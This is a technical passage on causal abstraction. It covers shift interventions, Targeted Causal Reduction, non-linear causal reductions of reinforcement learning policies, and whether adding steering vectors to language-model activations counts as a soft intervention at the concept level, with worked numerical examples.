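When a high-level variable has only a few values, we can't add to it in the ordinary sense, but a low-level shift may still correspond to some other change in it. Let X₁ be any integer and let X₂ := X₁. The high-level model is Y₂ := Y₁, and the same state map takes X₁ to Y₁ and X₂ to Y₂. Suppose we add 2 to the mechanism of X₂.

| X₁ | X₂ := X₁ + 2 | X₁ even? | X₂ even? | X₁ above 0? | X₂ above 0? |
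|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | no | no | no | no |
| −1 | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If τ records parity, adding 2 changes nothing in the high-level model, as in the multiplication example. If τ records whether a number is above 0, adding 2 has no high-level counterpart, because −3 and −1 both make Y₁ false, but Y₂ would have to be false for −3 and true for −1. The test in the previous section detects this failure.

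A shift can have a high-level counterpart under the threshold if the low-level variables take only certain values. Suppose X₁ is always −10 or 10. Adding 2 to the mechanism of X₂ leaves X₂ on the same side of 0, so the counterpart is to do nothing. Adding 15 gives 5 or 25, both above 0, so the counterpart is the hard intervention Y₂ ← true, which removes Y₂'s dependence on Y₁ even though X₂ still depends on X₁. The size of a shift relative to the values that occur therefore determines whether it acts on the high-level variable as no change, as a hard intervention or as nothing definable.

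Without such a restriction, few summaries give every shift a counterpart. If X₁ can be any integer, the only ones with finitely many values are remainders (such as parity or, for positive numbers, the last digit) and relabellings of them. If X₁ can be any real number, the only one with finitely many values is the trivial summary, which has the same value everywhere.

Suppose a summary of a real number has n possible values and every shift of the number has a counterpart on the summary. Adding an amount then permutes the n values, because subtracting the same amount must undo the change. Repeating any permutation of n things n! times (n! = 1 · 2 · … · n) returns everything to its place. Adding x is the same as adding x/n! n! times, so it leaves the summary unchanged. This holds for every x, so the summary is the same for all real numbers. A yes-or-no feature of an unrestricted real quantity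 can therefore have counterparts for some shifts, but not for all of them.

Soft restriction sets don't distinguish between shifts of an unbounded variable, so the consistency condition alone has to determine their counterparts. This condition is enough for real-valued high-level variables if all high-level interventions are shifts, because two different shifts of Z always produce different values of Z. This rules out the ambiguity that Massidda and colleagues found between "equals" and "and".

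### Targeted Causal Reduction

Physicists knew beforehand that the centre of mass was the right summary. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, by Armin Kekić, Bernhard Schölkopf and Michel Besserve, introduces Targeted Causal Reduction, a method for finding such summaries from simulations. A researcher chooses a target Y, such as the final speed of a system, and the method searches for one or a few high-level causes that explain how interventions change Y.

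The low-level model is the simulation. Each quantity at each time step is a variable, and its mechanism computes it from the previous step. The interventions are random shifts of these mechanisms. The researcher only needs to know how to run the simulation with and without shifts, not the causal graph.

Hard interventions are poorly suited to this purpose because they can block one another's effects, which happens more often in simulations with more variables. They are also unnatural in mechanics. Holding one of the two masses still would require an outside force that varies with the pull of the spring, and the centre of mass would then depend on the spring.

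The high-level model has a fixed form:

Y := α₁Z₁ + … + αₙZₙ + β + R

The causes Z₁ to Zₙ don't affect one another, R is random noise, and the method learns the coefficients. Each cause Zₖ has one list of weights, τₖ, for computing its value from the low-level variables, and another, ωₖ, for computing its shift from the low-level shifts. Different causes use different low-level variables. The high-level model doesn't allow direct interventions on the target Y, so every change in Y has to come through one of the causes. If direct interventions were allowed, the method could explain each change in Y as a direct shift of Y, which would be consistent but useless.

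### The consistency loss

An exact match is rarely possible in a real simulation, so the method minimises a measure of mismatch. For each random shift i, it compares two probability distributions over Y and Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ). One comes from running the shifted simulation and applying τ, the other from applying the shift ω(i) to the high-level model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero if two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The consistency loss is its average over the shifts, and it splits into two terms:

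average over i of [ KL(Z in the simulation, Z in the high-level model) + KL(Y given Z in the simulation, Y given Z in the high-level model) ]

The first term measures whether ω predicts how the shifts move the causes. The second measures whether the causes then predict the target by the same formula as in the undisturbed model, averaged over the values of Z that the shifted simulation produces. The loss is zero exactly when the distributional version of the consistency condition holds for almost all shifts. It is also never smaller than the mismatch in Y alone, so a small loss guarantees that the high-level model predicts the target's distribution well on average.

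The failed example with Y := X₁ + E₃ and Z = X₁ + X₂ shows what the second term adds. Let the outside inputs be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let the high-level model match the undisturbed low-level one. Shifting X₁ by 1 and X₂ by −3 leaves the distribution of Z unchanged, so the first term is 0, but it raises Y by 1 at every value of Z. Given Z, the variance of Y is 1.1, so the second term is 1² / (2 · 1.1) ≈ 0.45. A method that checked only whether shifts of the parts become shifts of Z would accept this summary.

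In practice, the algorithm calculates the divergence from means, variances and covariances, as if all distributions were normal. With several causes, it adds a penalty for causes that use the same low-level variables and another for solutions that put all the weight on one cause.

### When the solution is unique

Several summaries might fit equally well, and then the one the method finds would mean little. Proposition 3.4 of the paper rules this out for linear low-level models with normally distributed noise, under three further conditions. First, the target's own low-level variables must not influence the candidate causes. Second, every other low-level variable must receive shifts. Third, the shifts must be varied enough, which means they either come from a continuous distribution that covers all small shifts, or include the undisturbed case and at least as many linearly independent shifts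 as there are shifted variables. Loops among the variables are allowed.

There is then exactly one linear solution with a single cause and zero loss, apart from the scale of Z. Its τ contains the weights with which the parts enter the target directly, and its ω contains their total effects, including those through other parts. (The main text prints the wrong coefficient matrix in the formula for τ, but a later appendix has the right one.) In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y where each variable copies the one before, the weights are

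τ = (0, 0, 1), ω = (1, 1, 1)

Z = X₃ because only X₃ affects Y directly, but a shift anywhere in the chain raises Z by the same amount. Three independent shifts and the undisturbed case are enough to determine the solution for this chain.

With more than one cause, the zero-loss solution with the most causes is unique up to their scale and order, provided that effects along different paths to the target never cancel exactly. It divides the single-cause solution into parts that don't influence one another.

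The solution is no longer unique if some variable on the way to the target is never shifted. If X₃ is never shifted, both Z = X₂ and Z = X₃ have zero loss, since all the shifts pass through both. X₃ predicts Y better because it is closer to Y. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve consider X₂ the better causal explanation because the interventions act on it. The data give no basis for choosing between these two aims, so the set of interventions partly determines what counts as the cause.

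### Experiments on simulations

The first tests of the algorithm used random linear models that satisfy the assumptions, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Over 20 runs, the learned weights converged to those in the proposition. In a ten-variable model where two separate chains lead to the target, the method with two causes assigned one cause to each chain.

A second test used a ball that rolls between two wells separated by a hump. The ball starts on the left, and friction makes it settle in one of the wells. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations over 101 time points, with small random changes to the ball's velocity at each point, and used the side where the ball ended up as the target. The learned weights are largest around the decisive moment, when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to. A faster movement to the right raises Z, and a position further to the left just before the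 hump lowers it. The ball's position near the end would predict the outcome better, but by then a push can no longer change it. The result is an approximation because the system is not linear and a linear formula with normal noise can't exactly match its two outcomes.

The third test again used springs, with four masses of 0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5 moving freely in a plane. The target was the speed of their centre of mass along the diagonal. The researchers asked for two causes, and the method learned the horizontal motion and the vertical motion. Their coefficients, 0.220 and −0.226, were nearly equal in size, as a diagonal requires. (The sign is arbitrary because a cause can be multiplied by −1.) The interventions added to velocities, not forces, so a shift should count in proportion to the mass it acts on. Adding 1 to the speed of the heaviest mass raises the centre's speed by 1.5/3 = 0.5,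 while adding 1 to the speed of the lightest raises it by only 0.06. The learned weights of ω were proportional to the masses.

The penalties were necessary in this test, because without them the horizontal velocities late in the simulation appeared in both causes. The method with penalties also separated two unconnected groups of four masses and ignored motion at right angles to the target. Each of these systems has a known answer, so the agreement is good evidence that the algorithm works where a simple linear summary exists, but weaker evidence that it works on simulations whose summary is unknown.

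### Average and worst-case error

The consistency loss is an average, so it can be small even when the error on rare interventions is large. In the example with Y := X₁ + E₃ and Z = X₁ + X₂, suppose the high-level model multiplies Z by 1/3 to predict Y. Shifting X₁ by i₁ and X₂ by i₂ raises Z by 3i₁ + i₂, so the predicted change in Y is i₁ + i₂/3, while the true change is i₁, an error of i₂/3. If 99 of 100 interventions shift only X₁ and the remaining one adds 3 to X₂, the average error is 0.01 and the largest is 1. If shifts of X₂ can be of any size, the error has no upper bound.

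In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern measure error by its maximum over interventions. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve use the average so that researchers can give more weight to the interventions they consider relevant. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* also uses an average, over both interventions and outside inputs. It calls a high-level model an η-approximate transformation if the average distance between the two sides of the consistency equation is at most η. Its Theorem 4 bounds this distance by a linear function of the learning objective, provided that no learned mechanism can magnify a difference in its inputs by more than a fixed factor. Reducing the objective therefore lowers the bound on the average error, but doesn't guarantee a lower maximum error.

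The choice between an average and a maximum should depend on how someone will use the high-level model. An average is reasonable for explaining what usually drives a target, if the random shifts resemble the disturbances that occur in practice. For selecting an intervention, the maximum over the available interventions is safer, because searching for a large effect may lead to shifts that were rare in training, but it is harder to estimate from samples.

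### Non-linear reductions

Many systems have no good linear summary. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, allow τ and ω to be non-linear but keep the linear step from Z to Y. An example from the class of models they analyse is

X₁ := E₁, X₂ := X₁² + E₂, Y := 3X₁ + 2(X₂ − X₁²) + E₃

with Z = 3X₁ + 2(X₂ − X₁²). Substituting the mechanisms gives Z = 3E₁ + 2E₂, so shifts i₁ and i₂ always raise Z by 3i₁ + 2i₂. Adding 1 to the mechanism of X₁ has these effects when E₂ = 0:

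| E₁ | X₁, X₂ before | X₁, X₂ after | Z before | Z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 9 | 4, 16 | 9 | 12 |

X₂ rises by 3 in the first row and by 7 in the second, but Z rises by 3 in both. The state map undoes the non-linearity by subtracting from each variable what its causes contribute, leaving the outside input plus the shift.

Kekić and colleagues prove that this construction gives an exact reduction whenever the noise is normal and the target depends on the parts only through such differences. This narrow class excludes more ordinary targets such as Y := 3X₁ + 2X₂ + E₃. There, shifting X₁ changes the spread of Y as well as its average, but shifting Z in a linear high-level model changes only the average, so no exact reduction exists.

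The uniqueness result is broader. It covers models that add noise and shifts to the mechanisms' outputs, under a mild condition on the noise that normal distributions satisfy. If an exact reduction exists for all possible shifts, and Z has some effect on Y, then τ is unique up to scale and an added constant. Suppose two solutions have the same scale and constant. Both must predict the same average for Y under every shift, so their difference, as a function of the outside inputs, averages to zero over the noise wherever the shift centres that noise. With normal noise, only the zero function averages to zero at every centre, so the two solutions must be the same.

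The argument relies on every possible shift, but an experiment can try only some. The linear method has a guarantee for finitely many shifts, but the non-linear one does not. Its developers conjecture that if the shifts leave out a whole region, infinitely many non-linear reductions can bring the linear method's loss to zero. They add a penalty that favours a normal distribution for Z, which improved the results when the shifts covered too narrow a range. In tests on ten artificial models with nine parts and one target, the method recovered the known solution, but the researchers generated ten million different shifts with 1,024 samples each.

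They then applied the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The shifts were small random changes to the chosen actions, and the target was the total reward. One policy had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The task is the same in both directions, but the learned τ assigned higher values to clockwise swings, and the policy did earn more reward on average when swinging clockwise. For a second policy, according to ω, more negative torque late in an attempt would raise the reward. In recordings, this policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and had to swing it round again.

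In a simulated table tennis task, the method associated low rewards with a robot arm that swung forward too early, and with balls that landed near the net or towards the outside edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted the second finding, since more balls passed above the racket than below it and more passed on the outer side. These checks support the particular explanations, but they don't establish that the high-level model predicts the effect of every shift, because the tasks have no known solution to compare it with.

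### Reductions without a target

These methods rely heavily on the target to narrow the choice of summary, because consistency alone hardly restricts it. In the linear model with X₂ := 2X₁ + E₂, any weighted sum Z = aX₁ + bX₂ turns shifts into shifts, with ω mapping shifts of i₁ and i₂ to a shift of (a + 2b)i₁ + bi₂ in Z. Even a = b = 0 is consistent, because Z is then always 0 and ω maps every shift to 0.

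Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, study this problem for linear models with shifts. They add a second loss that favours the consistent summary that best captures the variation of the low-level variables. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum with the greatest variance for weights of a given total size. If E₁ and E₂ are independent with variance 1, principal component analysis would choose Z proportional to X₁ + 2.41X₂, which accounts for 97% of the total variance. Changing the coefficient 2 would change these weights, and Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the preferred abstraction varies with the causal coefficients.

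The rule excludes the trivial solution, but the summary that varies most may not be the one that matters for a given outcome. For the target Y := X₁ + E₃, the right summary is X₁, while the principal component gives X₂ more than twice the weight of X₁. A researcher with a target in mind should therefore include it when choosing the summary.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues model each genetic change as a vector added to a cell's hidden numbers. Their model keeps all the information, because the measured state and the hidden numbers determine each other. They prove that if the hidden numbers are normally distributed and the observed shifts point in enough independent directions, the distributions of measurements under different shifts determine the hidden numbers up to a rotation or reflection. With two hidden numbers, this requires an undisturbed sample and two shifts that aren't multiples of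 each other.

The result lets us predict combinations of changes that the data contain separately, but not the effect of a new kind of change. Suppose changing one gene adds (1, 0), changing a second adds (0, 1) and changing a third adds (1, 1). Data on the first two genes are enough to predict the effect of changing both. Changing the third gene alone has the same effect, but we can't learn this from data on the other two, because nothing in those data connects the third gene with its vector. Knowing that interventions act as shifts in the high-level model is therefore not enough to predict which shift a new intervention produces.

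## Whether adding a steering vector is a soft intervention

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. Steering adds a vector to this list:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. For example, to make a model use more emojis, a researcher can compute v by averaging the model's activations over prompts that ask for emojis and subtracting the average over matched prompts that don't.

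Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering satisfies the criteria for a causal intervention because it targets specific causal variables, changes them in a controlled way and has predictable effects downstream. This combines a claim about the network itself, whose variables are activations, with a claim about a high-level model, whose variables are concepts such as politeness. Steering is a soft intervention on the network by definition, but it is a soft intervention on the high-level model only under premises that may be false.

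### Steering and other edits to a network

Let F be the mechanism that computes h from earlier activations. Steering replaces F with F + αv, which is a shift intervention and therefore a soft one. It also meets the stricter definition of Massidda and colleagues, since a shift adds no new causes of h. If the layer ends by adding a constant bias vector, adding αv to that bias has the same effect as steering at every token.

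*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) classifies setting a unit to zero as a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) as a soft one. The table below applies the same distinction to other common edits to activations. In it, r · h is again the component of h along a direction r of length 1.

| Edit | New activations | Kind of intervention |
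|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | chosen units take the value 0, or their average over many inputs | hard |
| Patching | chosen units take their values from another run | hard |
| Removing a direction | h − (r · h)r | hard on the component along r, which becomes 0 |
| Clamping a feature | h + (c − r · h)r | hard on the component along r, which becomes c |
| Adding a vector | h + αv | shift |
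| Adding random noise | h plus a random vector | random shift |
| Affine replacement | a new affine function of earlier activations | soft |
| Changing weights | the old formula with new coefficients | soft |

Adding a vector and removing a direction are different kinds of edit, even if both use the same direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both on a direction d that distinguishes the languages a model can write in. After an addition, the component along d still depends on the input. Removal replaces the activation h with h − ((h − μ) · d)d, where μ is an average activation. This sets the component along d to μ · d regardless of the input.

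Some edits called steering are not shifts. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an edit meant to make a model see object B instead of object A. It moves h from A's vector towards B's by an amount proportional to h's component along A's vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular and h has components of 3 along A's and 1 along B's, the edit changes those components to 0 and 4. The component along A's vector always becomes 0, as under a hard intervention, while the component along B's still depends on the input.

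Clamping a feature is only approximately a hard intervention if the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks. The first translates activations into a long list of features that are mostly zero, and the second translates the features back into activations. Geiger and colleagues point out that the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so the translation loses some information even before anyone clamps a feature.

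### From activations to concepts

Suppose a high-level model contains a variable C for a concept, and its output Y depends on C. Adding αv to h is a soft intervention on C alone if four premises hold:

1. A state map reads C from h.
2. The addition doesn't change any other concept that the state map reads from h.
3. Later layers use C in the way the high-level model specifies.
4. The state map is still correct at h + αv.

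The usual argument that a state map exists relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that C = r · h for some direction r. Adding αv then changes C by α(r · v), whatever h was. Two activations with the same C before the addition also have the same C after it, so the edit passes the test for having a high-level counterpart, which is a shift of C.

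Ostermann and colleagues don't claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. They consider approximate linearity sufficient if additions have predictable effects on behaviour. This is reasonable for adapting a model to a task. But if C isn't exactly linear in h, adding the same vector changes C by different amounts on different inputs, so the counterpart is no longer exactly a shift.

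### Moving one concept without another

Steering can change a second concept by accident. For example, suppose the activation h has two components, and the state map defines politeness as A = (1, 0) · h and formality as B = (0.6, 0.8) · h. Before steering, h is (2, 1).

| Vector added | h | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 3, 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 3, 0.25 | 3 | 2 |

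Adding the vector (1, 0), the direction used to read politeness, also raises formality by 0.6. To change politeness alone, the added vector must be perpendicular to the direction used to read formality, (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) meets this condition, because 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · (−0.75) = 0.

Adding (1, 0) still has a high-level counterpart, a soft intervention that shifts A by 1 and B by 0.6. The difficulty arises only if the high-level model omits either variable. If Y := A + B, adding (1, 0) raises Y by 1.6 and adding (1, −0.75) raises it by 1, although both raise A by 1. A model in which Y depends only on A can't predict both results, just as a model with only total cholesterol can't predict the effects of different diets.

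The usual way of building steering vectors can easily cause this problem. If the polite prompts in a sample are on average 1 unit more polite and 0.6 units more formal than the others, the difference between the average activations is (1, 0).

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes causal separability, the assumption that would prevent such side effects. Under this assumption, one can intervene independently on concepts that don't logically interfere with each other. A related assumption is that some way of measuring angles, called a causal inner product, makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. In the example, (1, −0.75) changes only politeness and (0, 1.25) changes only formality. These vectors are perpendicular if one measures angles in the coordinates A and B, though not in the usual sense.

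Finding these coordinates requires knowing both readouts, and the coordinates may not exist if there are many concepts. Suppose the network also represents a third concept, which the state map reads as (0, 1) · h. Only the zero vector leaves both this concept and formality unchanged, so no steering vector can change politeness alone. The same happens in larger networks if the readouts of the other concepts span the whole activation space.

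Researchers often compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* does this with activations of 2,048 numbers, where a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the language direction. If only the steering vector changes the language of the output, the change isn't an effect that any disturbance of that size would produce. But the comparison doesn't test whether the steering vector also changes a second concept, because the random vectors are nearly perpendicular to that concept's direction too.

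### Whether later layers use the concept

Researchers often find concepts by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. As Geiger and colleagues stress, a probe can succeed even if the representation it reads has no influence on the output.

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found both cases in the same steering vectors from large language models. They studied verb bias, a verb's graded preference for one sentence structure over another. When they edited the vectors towards chosen values of verb bias, the models' choice of structure shifted systematically. The vectors also contained error signals that could in principle drive learning from examples in the prompt, but the models didn't use these signals when producing text. A high-level model in which the error signals affect the output would therefore have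 a good state map but the wrong mechanism.

The distinction also matters for where the vectors come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text they took activations from and kept the steering procedure the same. They tested three models on tasks such as mentioning a given object, adopting a style or refusing requests. They counted a trial as a success if the output showed the behaviour and remained readable.

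Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded in 48% of trials on average, while vectors averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour succeeded in only 20%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most effective activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. A high-level model may therefore need separate variables for "the text so far contains emojis" and "the next words will contain emojis", because raising the first does not necessarily raise the second.

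### Yes-or-no concepts

Steering vectors are real-valued, but many high-level concepts have only two values. Suppose that a concept is present when the component of h along some direction is positive, and that this component ranges from −3 to 3 on natural inputs.

| Component before | Present? | After adding 2 | Present? | After adding 4 | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | −1 | no | 1 | yes |
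| −1 | no | 1 | yes | 3 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 5 | yes | 7 | yes |

As in the earlier threshold example, adding 2 has no high-level counterpart, because it switches the concept on at −1 but not at −3. If the natural values are evenly spread between −3 and 3, adding 2 raises the share of inputs with the concept from 1/2 to 5/6. This share rises smoothly with the strength of steering, even though each input switches at a single strength. A smooth average effect therefore doesn't show that the concept is graded.

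Adding 4 makes the concept present on every input, so its counterpart is the hard intervention C ← yes, but it also produces values of up to 7. Switching every input to "yes" requires adding more than 3, which raises the highest natural value from 3 to above 6. Suppose the next layer responds only to values between 0 and 6. On natural inputs, this is indistinguishable from responding to all values above 0. After adding 4, inputs that started above 2 exceed 6, and the next layer treats them as "no". Steering towards the concept would remove it from the inputs where it was strongest, and "above 0" would no longer be the right state map. Clamping the component at 2 also gives C ← yes and keeps the component within its natural range.

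This matters in practice because researchers often try large steering strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* measures strength in multiples of the average distance between two languages along the direction d, and allows values up to 30. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) separately tests steering at the size of a naturally occurring change.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

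The best evidence for a soft intervention at the high level comes from a model in which the concept is a matter of degree. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept c, such as a personality it might adopt. Let c′ stand for the absence of c, and x for the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

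log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the concept given the prompt. The first term on the right is the prior belief, and the second is the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt add to the evidence, while steering adds a constant to the prior. On this account, steering is a shift of the log-odds by the same amount on every input. A shift of 2 has these effects:

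| Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 99% |

The probability rises by different amounts, but the log-odds always rise by 2. Additions of every size have a counterpart in this model, unlike in the yes-or-no model.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 example answers in the persona and while varying the steering strength. For half of the statements, the answer that matched the persona was "no", so a vector that only made "yes" more likely wouldn't have raised the match overall. When they fitted their formula to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others, the predictions had a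 correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The test is demanding because the formula had to fit many combinations of steering strength and number of examples. But Bigelow and colleagues infer the belief from the answers, not the activations. Their results support a high-level model in which steering shifts a tendency to answer in a certain way. The results don't establish that a particular part of h represents this tendency, or that the vector leaves other concepts unchanged.

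### Controlling a network and explaining it

Geiger and colleagues include steering in their theory of causal abstraction, but distinguish control from explanation. If interchange interventions show which activations carry a high-level variable, researchers can control the network through those activations. The reverse doesn't hold, because steering can act on activations that have the same value on every input.

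For example, let the output be Y := A + D, where D is 0 on every input. Copying D from another run replaces 0 with 0, so Y stays the same, but adding 3 to D raises Y by 3. D can therefore be used to control the output, even though it contributes nothing to the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

In Section 3.7 of their paper, Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to define the intervention map ω on steering edits instead of interchange interventions. Such an analysis may reveal how to control the network's reasoning, but they write that it "will fail to uncover how the network reasons".

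Their treatment of ablation suggests why. They represent an ablation by a high-level model with three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that records whether the researcher has erased the concept. Y is the network's normal output if Z is 0, and the degraded output the researcher expects without the concept if Z is 1. The consistency condition tests whether the ablation has the expected effect. But the model has no variable for the concept itself, so it can't represent how the network uses the concept.

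A similar model for steering replaces the switch with the strength S. Steering at strength α is then the hard intervention S ← α, as with the explicit offset variable described earlier. If Y's mechanism lists the network's output for each input and strength, the consistency condition holds for every vector, even a random one. The model becomes informative when its mechanism is simpler than the network, such as a rule that refusals become more likely as S rises.

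*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between control and explanation. A steering experiment shows that the output distribution varies with α, which makes the vector a "control handle". The claim that the network represents honesty is stronger, because it means that the vector corresponds to an internal variable the network uses to compute its output. The vector might instead combine several concepts, or exploit a shortcut that works only on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues would accept the stronger claim given evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text and affects only a limited part of the activations. Ideally, researchers would also find a causal abstraction in which interventions on the vector combine correctly with the rest of the computation.

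They also object that the vector may not be unique, but this is a weaker reason for doubt because several low-level interventions can share one high-level counterpart, as setting X₂ to 4 or 6 did in the multiplication model. If later layers read only two concepts from 2,048 activations, a vector can vary in 2,046 independent ways without changing its effect on either concept. Lack of uniqueness does count against the claim that one particular vector is the network's representation of honesty.

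Such overstatement may be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, though they note that some of the wording may reflect the field's conventions.

Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues the pragmatic reply that interpretability research should aim for success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than an account of the network's internals. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. The appropriate standard depends on how the vector will be used. A developer who can test a vector on the kind of prompts it will be used with needs only a vector that controls the model's behavior,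 but predicting its effect on new kinds of prompts requires some account of why it works.

### The circularity argument

A more basic objection to calling steering a high-level intervention is that no result can count against the high-level model if researchers always choose the description to fit the result. For example, they can describe a vector as an intervention on politeness if it changes only politeness, or as an intervention on both politeness and formality if it changes both.

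Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove a general version of this objection. They distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a model. An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions.

Their paper opens with a dialogue. Sofia believes A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. She accepts an attempt only if B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, as she predicted, so this procedure would have confirmed her prediction even if B caused A.

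Sofia uses the model's own definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on B if B responds to its causes as the intervention specifies, all other variables respond to theirs as before, and no new dependencies appear. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for the intervention. Under this definition, every causal model that fits the observational data is valid, and no experiment can refute it.

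It is hard to avoid this interpretation, because four plausible requirements lead to it:

- An action that has the same effects as an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as any intervention.

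An action that changes the distribution counts as the intervention d only if the model's prediction for d is correct. Suppose such an action counts as d. Since it creates no new dependencies, some intervention d′, perhaps on all the variables at once, has the same effects. If we add d′ to the model's interventions, the action counts as d′ because their effects are the same, and it still counts as d because adding d′ doesn't change that. An action can't count as two interventions with different effects, so d must have the same effects as d′, and therefore as the action.

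In the two-dimensional example, suppose the two numbers in h vary independently on natural inputs, each normally distributed with variance 1. Politeness and formality then have a correlation of 0.6, and two causal models fit the data equally well. In one, politeness causes formality, with B := 0.6A plus noise, and in the other, formality causes politeness, with A := 0.6B plus noise.

| Vector | Change in A and B | Shifts if A causes B | Shifts if B causes A |
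|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0.6 | A by 1 | A by 0.64, B by 0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 and 0 | A by 1, B by −0.6 | A by 1 |

Both models can account for both vectors. For example, in the second model, shifting B by 0.6 raises A by 0.36, and a direct shift to A adds the remaining 0.64. But both models are wrong about the network, which computes the two numbers separately, so neither concept causes the other.

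### Interpretations that allow a model to fail

Jørgensen and colleagues examine several ways out of the circle, each of which gives up at least one of the four requirements. One is to count only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. They illustrate this with a model in which each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. An action that raises average LDL by 1 raises the average score by 2, while a model based on total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5. If the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the result refutes the total cholesterol model. A defender who could say that the action also intervened directly on heart disease would never have to give that model up.

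This rule is too strict for steering. It excludes every soft intervention that leaves a concept dependent on its causes, so it would settle by definition whether adding a steering vector is a soft intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues defend the rule by warning that attributing unexpected results to soft interventions may lead back to the circular interpretation.

Another option is to treat each action as an intervention on a single variable. In the example, (1, −0.75) raises politeness by 1 and leaves formality unchanged, so it counts as a shift of politeness. If politeness caused formality, formality would rise by 0.6, so that model fails. The vector (1, 0) raises formality by 0.6, so it counts as a shift of formality. If formality caused politeness, politeness would rise by 0.36, but it rises by 1, so that model fails too.

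This is the right result for both models, but the rule can also lead us to reject correct ones. The vector (1, −0.75) changes both numbers in h, but under the rule it counts as a shift of the first number alone. The correct model, in which the numbers are independent, then wrongly predicts that the second number stays the same.

A third approach counts only the simplest action that could implement an intervention. This requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the causal model, and the result can depend on which measure is used. For steering vectors, an obvious measure is length. The shortest vector that raises politeness by 1 is (1, 0), which has length 1, while (1, −0.75) has length 1.25. The simplest action by this measure is therefore the vector that also changes formality.

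Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction usually leads to a regress, because ω translates low-level interventions into high-level ones without settling which actions count as the low-level ones. Settling that seems to require a still lower level. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, which engineers build as causal models. When someone adds αv to h, it is clear which low-level intervention they are performing.

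Beckers and Halpern's approach can determine the high-level counterpart. If researchers fix the state map before steering and derive ω from it, they can't choose the counterpart to suit the result. With the readouts (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding (1, 0) has to count as a shift of politeness by 1 and of formality by 0.6, because these are direct shifts of two concepts read from the same layer. A high-level model with Y := A + B then predicts that Y rises by 1.6, so the model is wrong if Y rises by 1.

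Jørgensen and colleagues object that abstraction doesn't guarantee correct predictions about actions. In their example, X is a number from 1 to 4, and the high-level model represents it by two independent binary digits. Setting X to 1 makes both digits 0. If we treat this as an intervention on the second digit alone, the high-level model wrongly predicts that the first digit remains random. But an ω derived from the state map maps the action to an intervention on both digits, which gives the correct prediction. The example is therefore a problem for the single-variable rule but not for deriving ω in advance.

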